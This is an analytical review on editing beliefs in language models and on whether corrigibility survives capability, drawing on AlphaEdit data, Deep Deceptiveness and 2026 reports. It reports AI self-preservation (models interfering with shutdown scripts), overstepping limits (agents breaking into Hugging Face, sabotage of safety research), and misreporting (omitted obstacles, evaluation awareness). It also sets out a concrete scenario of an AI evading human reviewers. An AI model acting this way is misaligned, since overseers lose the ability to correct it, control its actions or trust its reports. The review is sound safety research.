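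The table covers nine of the models after editing with AlphaEdit. The middle column gives a typical score on unrelated MMLU questions after one example. The last column shows how many of the 12 combinations of subject and level had that score fall below 30% after 10,000 examples. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Unrelated questions after one example (%) | Collapses out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
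| Llama 3.2 1B | 44 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59 | 12 |
| Llama 3 8B | 63 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 | 0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 54 | 0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 75 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 73 | 12 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 82 | 12 |

Within the Llama family, the two larger models withstood editing much better. But the largest model tested, Mistral Large, collapsed in every case after ten examples, while the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B never did. Model family mattered more than size in these tests, perhaps because AlphaEdit's settings suit some architectures better than others. Ren and colleagues had already seen AlphaEdit fail in a smaller Mistral model.

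The scores on the edited facts are even harder to interpret. In the editing results, they are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each score is based on 24 questions. A model that guessed would often score between 8% and 42%.

A broken model can score higher on the edited facts than a working one. After 10,000 examples, Gemma 2B scored 22.95% on the unrelated questions in ten of the 12 cases. In those ten cases, its score on the edited fact depended only on the subject: 45.83% for biology and history, 54.17% for economics and 58.33% for physics. This is what we would expect if the model chose the same letter every time and the right answers were unevenly spread across the letters. Llama 3.3 70B, which still worked, averaged 37.5% on the edited facts. We therefore can't use these scores to tell which models are easier to edit.

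Luo and colleagues also tested ReLearn, an unlearning method that trains a model to give a replacement answer. In the 8B and 70B Llama models, it left unrelated scores almost unchanged, but it also barely changed the scores on the target facts.

### Knowledge

Most of the evidence about knowledge compares different claims within one model, not models that know different amounts. Two such results fit the prediction. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were the hardest to implant with synthetic documents, and Cohen and colleagues found that edits to popular subjects carried over to logically related facts much less often than edits to random subjects.

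In *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, however, related statements that the probe had rated very likely or very unlikely shifted more than those it had rated near 0.5, so confidence did not make a belief stable. Part of this could be an artefact, since an estimate of 0.95 has little room to rise and a noisy extreme reading tends to be less extreme the next time. But unrelated statements showed no such pattern, so noise alone probably doesn't explain it.

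A better test would take two models of the same size, train one of them on far more text about a subject, and implant the same false claim in both. This would separate the effects of knowledge and size, which usually grow together.

### Reasoning at length

Slocum and colleagues tried to get Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, to reject six implanted claims by reasoning about them. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, called for increasingly rigorous analysis, told the model to think as if it had a full working day, or forced it to write a set number of tokens. In every version, they also told it to look for contradictions and question how reliable its knowledge was. None of the versions consistently weakened the beliefs. On the cake claim, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

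In at most 10% of cases, the model switched between the true claim and the false one while reasoning. When it did, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on plausible ones. More reasoning can therefore strengthen a false belief if the model's other knowledge doesn't clearly contradict it.

The tests stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model then began to repeat itself. That is short for a reasoning model, which can write tens of thousands of tokens on a hard problem. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of false beliefs fell in every 1,200 tokens of reasoning. The share left after n tokens would be

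0.9^(n/1,200),

or about 1.2% after 50,000 tokens. The experiment gives no sign of such a steady decline, since longer reasoning made little difference. But a model that repeats itself isn't making new checks, so the result doesn't show what would happen if it kept finding new ones.

Direct weight edits do much worse in reasoning models. Ren and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the same size with further training on written reasoning. A single ROME edit produced the new answer 80% of the time in the ordinary model and 36% of the time in the reasoning model. For AlphaEdit, the figures were 83% and 43%. The edits often produced the right next token, but further reasoning could undo them.

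The weight edits worked poorly, but the same model gave the new answer 85% of the time when the researchers put the new fact in the prompt. So although this looks like the predicted failure, reasoning training had not made the model resistant to new facts in general.

One reason may be that the original fact is still available after the edit. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) describes a prefix that can make a model edited with MEMIT give its old answer again. With the prefix, the old answer regains support at about the same layers as in the unedited model. But the prefix also improves recall in unedited models, so some of the effect may come from better recall in general. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) found that a single sparse mask, trained on a small set of edits, could recover the original answers for other edited facts. The text a model writes during a long chain of reasoning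 might sometimes lead it back to the old answer in a similar way.

### When the evidence is in view

Reasoning models also reject edits that conflict with the image they are given. *CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Vision-R1, a model that reasons about images. In one example, the image showed the distinctive central library of the Mexican university UNAM, but the edit changed the institution to Brasenose College, Oxford. The model appeared to accept the edit when the test supplied the beginning of the new answer. When it reasoned freely, it identified the library correctly and rejected the edit.

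That edit contradicts evidence the model can see, like an arithmetic exception that fails when someone counts the crates. The researchers tested many such cases by putting the new fact in the prompt and showing Vision-R1 a different photograph of the same subject. The model accepted and used the fact 57.2% of the time when the picture was compatible with it, but only 10.8% when the picture contradicted it.

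Changing the weights also damaged Vision-R1's ability to reason in its usual form, which is a separate problem from the model rejecting an edit as it reasons. After fine-tuning, LoRA training or WISE edits, none of its replies kept the format that separates its reasoning from its answer. With WISE, 68% of the replies were also garbled or repetitive. A test that scores only the answer could miss this damage.

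Training can also teach a reasoning model to follow an edit. The CRANE system looks up new facts in an external memory, and its training rewards the model for following a relevant fact even when it conflicts with the picture. The model did so in 96.9% of the conflicting cases. However, irrelevant edits affected almost a third of its replies to unrelated questions about images. In *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), models trained to reason through edited facts also did better than earlier methods on rephrased and multi-step questions. Reasoning can therefore help a model apply an edit to related questions or expose the edit's conflict with other information, depending on how the model was trained to resolve such conflicts.

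### Awareness of the edit

Training a model on descriptions of synthetic document fine-tuning did not protect it from the method. Slocum and colleagues also put a blog post about the technique in the prompt of models that already held false beliefs, and the models kept those beliefs just as firmly. A model can know that developers implant beliefs without knowing which of its own beliefs they implanted.

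More specific warnings helped little. The researchers put a summary of the false claim at the top of each training document and pointed out which parts were false, but this weakened only the egregious claims. Telling the model to pretend that a document was true had a larger effect, but the same instruction worked better in conversations.

These experiments varied what the model had read but not its ability to use that information. A more capable model might recognise a planted document without being warned about it, and treat it as role-play without being told to.

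### From these models to stronger ones

Almost all these comparisons use open models that are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026, and even the GPT-4.1 models are more than a year old. Belief rose with model size, which is some evidence that not every gain in ability makes editing harder. But this trend may not continue if later models acquire a skill that the tested ones lack.

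The skill most relevant to resisting an edit is questioning one's own beliefs. Training that rewards correct answers to maths or coding problems does little to teach a model to check whether something it learned about cakes is true. Slocum and colleagues think developers may eventually train models to do this better, but that it may also remain a niche skill with little use in most tasks. If this skill doesn't develop, a model could become much better at maths without becoming harder to edit.

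The tests also mostly vary one ability at a time, whereas a strong agent could suspect an edit, reason about it at length and then look for evidence. A detailed search result was already enough to shift implanted beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B. To test the prediction more directly, researchers could train successive models to find errors in their own knowledge, implant the same new claims in each, and give some of them access to a search engine. If the better models rejected the claims more often even without the search engine, internal consistency would be a more likely cause than outside evidence.

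## What follows for correcting an advanced AI system?

*AGI Ruin* uses the false sum as an analogy for a system that accepts correction from its developers. A system told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on, and the same is true of almost any other task. Yudkowsky concludes that accepting correction conflicts with the general reasoning that makes a system capable, much as 555 conflicts with addition. He adds that MIRI researchers tried and failed to find a consistent mathematical description of an agent that accepts shutdown without seeking it.

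The step from arithmetic to corrigibility needs about four premises:

1. A system capable enough to worry about pursues distant outcomes and looks for ways round obstacles.
2. Shutdown or retraining would make nearly any such outcome less likely.
3. The system can work this out, even in situations unlike its training.
4. Training it to defer adds an exception that holds only in situations like the training examples.

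If all four are true, the system will accept correction in tests and resist it later, when resistance would pay.

The third premise is the easiest to accept. Language models' training data contains many versions of this argument, so a capable model doesn't need to derive it independently.

In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, a 2021 discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised Yudkowsky's case for something like the first premise. To produce a plan that changes the world, a system has to forecast consequences, anticipate obstacles and find ways round them. Developers could in principle build a system that defers to people instead, but this tends to weaken its planning, so the first very capable systems probably won't be like that. Shah agreed that this kind of planning is what makes AI dangerous. But he expected it to develop gradually out of shallower rules of thumb,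 and thought that partial safeguards, such as having a system propose plans and leaving people to carry them out, might hold for long enough.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the same premise in an essay on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Companies will want systems that pursue results over years, but have little commercial reason to want one that pursues a result forever. A system could also take on a long project simply because it was instructed to. Much useful work, such as watching other systems for suspicious behaviour, needs no long-term goals at all. So the first premise is true of some advanced systems, and developers can partly choose which.

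The second premise holds for a system that judges its options only by their outcomes. The fourth is partly an empirical question. Narrow training can produce a habit that appears only in contexts like the training data. For example, one model became misaligned when a question mentioned fishing. Deference could also be limited to contexts like those it was trained in, though that experiment didn't test deference.

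### Is a disposition like a belief?

Forcing a system to accept a false sum contradicts something it already believes, but getting it to defer doesn't have to. A system can correctly believe that a shutdown would stop it from completing a delivery and still not resist. Similarly, an accountant can know that a forged invoice would save the firm and still not forge it, without holding contradictory beliefs.

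Yudkowsky thinks reality corrects false beliefs but not goals, so he expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its good intentions. This view also weakens his analogy between accepting shutdown and believing that 222 + 222 = 555. An AI could discover the arithmetic error by counting crates, but no observation could refute a willingness to be switched off.

The pressure on deference would therefore have to come from planning. Carlsmith's example is an AI that has to make money without breaking the law, which is harder than making money by any means. When the AI searches for profitable options, it will find some that the rule excludes and others that are nearly as bad but that the rule misses. If its training rewards profit and doesn't catch every offence, it will also reward some offences. This pressure is real, but its strength depends on how much the rule interferes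 with the AI's goal. A system that has to stop work when its task is finished gives up very little by complying. In the arithmetic case, an answer of 555 for 222 + 222 contradicts the correct answer of 444 even if the question rarely comes up.

Carlsmith doubts that capable agents must act as though they were maximising one fixed measure of outcomes. Some writers on AI risk argue that they must, because otherwise they could accept a series of trades that each looked acceptable but together left them worse off. Somebody who refuses to lie now, even if this will lead them to tell five lies later, isn't minimising lies over time. This inconsistency may leave them worse off, but the loss might be too small to push an agent into changing.

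### Going round a blocked thought

In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares (2023) describes how general reasoning could rebuild a habit that training had removed. He imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and sends experiments to a laboratory run by people. Its developers have trained it to break off any thought that leads towards deception.

1. The AI notices that longer instructions bring longer delays. The real cause is that people read them first, but the AI can't think about this, because its training has blocked thoughts about human review. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that a very long message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.
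2. It looks for a pattern, finds that the delays have something to do with the operators, and stalls.
3. A part of the AI that deals with stalled work tries a method that has solved other problems. It redraws the situation as a network of points and weighted links, which include the operators and how carefully each one checks.
4. A search of the network finds a solution: send a dozen or so small requests first, then send the long one on a particular weekday.

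The AI has now found a way past its overseers without thinking anything its training would block. The block doesn't cover thoughts about networks, and extending it to them might make the AI worse at strategy games or at routing traffic. Similarly, a system that can't add 222 and 222 directly can still get the correct total by adding 221 and 223.

In the story, deceiving the operators would serve the AI's goal, and a general reasoner is good at finding useful facts in unfamiliar ways. Preventing deception in a weaker system is therefore little evidence that the same training would work on a more capable one, since the weaker system may have had only one way to arrive at deception, which training blocked. Soares sees two solutions. Developers could build an AI whose goals deception would not serve, or they could ensure that it never combines its methods to arrive at deception, which would take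 a deep understanding of how it thinks.

Soares calls the story fanciful, and Mark Xu, who commented on a draft, asked why the AI would take such an elaborate route when a more mundane one should be closer. A larger problem is that the training in the story is a superficial edit, since it blocks a thought but leaves the goal alone. An AI that wanted its operators to understand its plans would presumably still want this when it redrew the problem as a network. Soares replies, in a footnote about a similar case, that making an AI care deeply about something is "rather tricky". That may be true, but Soares assumes it in the story, so the story isn't evidence for it.

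### How much of deference is unnatural?

MIRI's 2015 paper on corrigibility requires, among other things, that an agent shut down on request, neither resist nor seek shutdown, and not create other agents that would resist shutdown. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that only the requirement not to resist is "anti-natural", meaning that no straightforward ranking of final outcomes can express it. Developers could discourage an AI from creating a successor that nobody can switch off in the same way as other disasters, such as steering an asteroid into the Earth, by ranking outcomes that people can reverse above those they can't. One reader doubted that this covers everything, since the state of the universe in 100 years may not reveal whether an AI manipulated somebody in 2032.

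If the post is right, developers need to maintain only one exception against the system's planning. A small calculation shows why even that one is hard. Suppose that an agent expects a score of V if it keeps working and S if its developers shut it down, which they will do with probability q. Disabling the switch raises its expected score by

V − [(1 − q)V + qS] = q(V − S).

With V = 100, S = 0 and q = 0.1, the gain is 10, so the agent will disable the switch if it loses less than 10 by doing so.

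A proposal called utility indifference adds V − S to the agent's score whenever it shuts down, which reduces the gain from disabling the switch to zero. The added amount must be exact. If it is 101 instead of 100, the agent prefers to be shut down, and if it is 99, the agent still gains 0.1 by disabling the switch. V can also change, as when a setback cuts it to 60, so the amount has to be calculated from V at the moment of shutdown. Even then, the agent has no reason to keep the switch working. *Simplifying Corrigibility* adds that nobody knows how to build this into current machine-learning systems, and treats the proposal mainly as a sign that an agent that doesn't resist shutdown is possible.

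Another researcher, replying to Yudkowsky, described deference as a property with a clear boundary of its own. Suppose that a cleaner breaks a valuable vase. With invented ratings out of ten, the owner's reactions might be:

| What the cleaner does | Owner's rating |
|---|---|
| Tells the owner | 8 |
| Clears up the pieces and says nothing | 5 |
| Hides the pieces badly and denies everything | 1 |
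| Buys an identical vase and lies convincingly | 9 |

The last rating is high only because the owner never finds out. The two well-rated options are far apart, and the options between them are rated poorly. If a system starts out honest, small steps towards concealment lower its rating, so training pushes it back towards honesty. The system also doesn't have to learn an exact boundary, because many different lines would separate the two groups.

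If this is right, deference is more like arithmetic modulo 111, a consistent alternative that a system could learn as a whole, than like a single false sum. But the gap is easy to see only because the table arranges the options in a line. Real plans differ in many ways at once, and a series of steps that are each rated well might lead from honesty to successful deceit. A system capable enough to plan the whole deception in advance could also skip the intermediate steps. The researcher who proposed the idea offers it as an intuition about what to look for, and doesn't think it gives a robust training method.

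### Building on what the model has learned

Carlsmith's main reply is that developers don't have to create the idea of deference from nothing. A language model learns what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness from its original training text, before it learns to act as an agent. It could understand these ideas without caring about them, but learning them so early makes them more likely to shape its motives. Human evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares often compare to AI training, could not have made people want genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently.

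Carlsmith also thinks the learned concept can be somewhat wrong. Suppose one AI cares about honesty and another about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matches honesty throughout training. The second AI is harder to predict, but it is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation that matters. Image classifiers make mistakes on altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person, yet they recognise most new pictures of cats. Finding the most catlike image possible would require a far more accurate concept of a cat. He thinks deference is mainly a classification task, like sorting pictures, because the system has to recognise and reject actions that would evade control.

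This is a good answer to the claim that a system's motives must be exactly right, but a weaker one to *Deep Deceptiveness*. When a system plans towards a goal, its search can turn up precisely the harmful actions that its idea of honesty fails to exclude, whereas an ordinary photograph of a cat wasn't found by searching for pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Carlsmith accepts this and calls it the "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem. He also thinks that a rule against harmful actions needs enough weight that a large prize won't outweigh it, but not so much that the system becomes too cautious to be useful. He would rely partly on limiting what the system can do, so that it has few ways around the rule. Even so, he thinks it is extremely dangerous to depend on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to turn down power.

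Owain Evans, whose team discovered emergent misalignment, predicted in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that training a misaligned model on a small set of very ethical answers in one field would make it behave better in other fields too. His prediction fits the evidence that training can strengthen a whole character as well as a single habit.

Evans doesn't think this would be enough. Developers want one particular kind of good character, whereas almost any bad character counts as misaligned. Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave is about 100 pages long, and a few examples of kindness would leave most of it unspecified. Developers also need the good character to be very reliable. If each of a billion monthly users had a 1-in-1,000 chance of encountering seriously misaligned behaviour, about a million people would encounter it each month.

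### With the concept or against it

When correcting a model, a developer can ask whether it could reach the new behaviour from other things it knows or values, or whether its ordinary reasoning would lead back to what the developer is trying to remove. The false claims that researchers implanted through documents fit this distinction fairly well. Claims about recent events were easy to implant, but a model that had learned an inverse-cube law of gravity still rejected that law when asked to criticise it.

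When a model has a false belief, its other knowledge usually supports the correction, because the truth fits the rest of what it has learned about the world. But the mistake can have support too, for instance if much of the training text repeats it. Even a true correction may not produce a coherent change. Teaching models the true results of cancer trials raised their scores on direct comparisons but barely affected their treatment recommendations.

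The rest of what a model has learned mostly makes dangerous knowledge harder to remove. A model that retains knowledge of how viruses enter cells already has part of what it needs to rebuild whatever the developer removed, and further training often restores unlearned knowledge. Teaching the model to refuse is easier, since it can already recognise a dangerous request, but refusal leaves the knowledge in place. If the weights will be public, filtering dangerous material out of the training text looks more promising than either method.

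The effects of correcting a specific bad habit depend a lot on how the developer describes the habit. Evans's team found that Claude gave a lower probability of the AI investment bubble bursting when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, but not when the company was Google or OpenAI. A developer could train Claude to correct only its answers about Anthropic's shares. Training it to give disinterested advice would use a concept it already has, and should be more likely to correct similar answers that nobody has tested. That change would also be broader, so the developer would have to check that the model hadn't become biased against Anthropic.

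How to correct a behavior also depends on its cause. Evans described an Anthropic experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research in a real codebase. If both behaviors came from a change in the model's character, stopping the cheating might not have stopped the sabotage.

*Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* describes how a model whose failures are corrected one by one behaves well near its training examples and worse in the gaps between them. For a while, ChatGPT refused to explain how to make methamphetamine but answered when the question mixed capital and small letters. Developers can search for such gaps automatically, perhaps with a trusted AI that invents a million strange situations, and train each failure away. That works only if the model doesn't hide its failures, so nearly every other correction depends on the model deferring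 to its developers.

A model can learn to accept correction, because human writing contains plenty of people who do. But if the model also has a task that a shutdown would interrupt, the task works against the correction. In one set of experiments, models with maths problems to solve interfered with a script that was about to shut them down. Another team read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the problems. When that team told the models that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, the interference stopped completely. The original experimenters reply that some models interfered even after explicit instructions, and that interference was more common when the instructions were in the developer's part of the prompt.

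So at least some of the resistance arose because the system had two conflicting instructions and wasn't told which took priority. That is much easier to correct than a stable goal of survival. A developer can reduce the conflict in advance by giving the system shorter tasks and stating explicitly that stopping when told to counts as doing the job properly. Neither measure would help if the system had acquired a long-term goal of its own.

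### What OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

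The instructions rely on the models' existing concept of reporting an obstacle, which they evidently understand. The instructions also leave the weights unchanged, so they can't damage anything stored there. But the underlying tendency presumably remains, and a developer using the same models outside Codex would need to supply similar instructions. This narrow fix to a product doesn't show that OpenAI could make an equally narrow change to the models. In the tests, the models also took fewer improper actions but made more omissions.

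An earlier result looks more like a change in the model itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then used the incident to build a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would overstep its limits. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

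OpenAI presents this as a sign that the newer model better understands what users intend. If so, the correction came through a general concept. Comparing the two models gives weak evidence about narrow fixes, because many other things changed between them. A test based on a known incident also can't show how the model behaves in situations that nobody has thought of. Tests may be getting harder to trust in general, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

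Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which starts from the observation that nobody really knows how large language models work internally. In December 2026 the team's *Interpretability team priorities update* announced a shift from trying to explain networks completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Complete explanations had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text were making good progress. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had already made a similar shift, which he describes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

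This matters most for the second of Soares's solutions, in which developers understand a system well enough to stop it from ever combining its methods into deception. If the teams best placed to provide that understanding don't expect it soon, developers shouldn't count on it for the next few generations of models. Narrow edits may still be possible despite the change of priorities, because editing one mechanism may not require explaining all the others. Without that explanation, though, it is hard to rule out untested side effects.

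Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on the translation tools, though the team says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A monitor can catch a failed correction while the model is running, which is useful when nobody can verify the correction in advance, but only if there is something to detect. Evans, whose team has worked on similar tools, says they can recover information a model is hiding but sometimes produce made-up explanations. He thinks the tools may be able to detect when a hidden trigger has activated harmful behaviour, but is less hopeful that they can find a trigger before it goes off.
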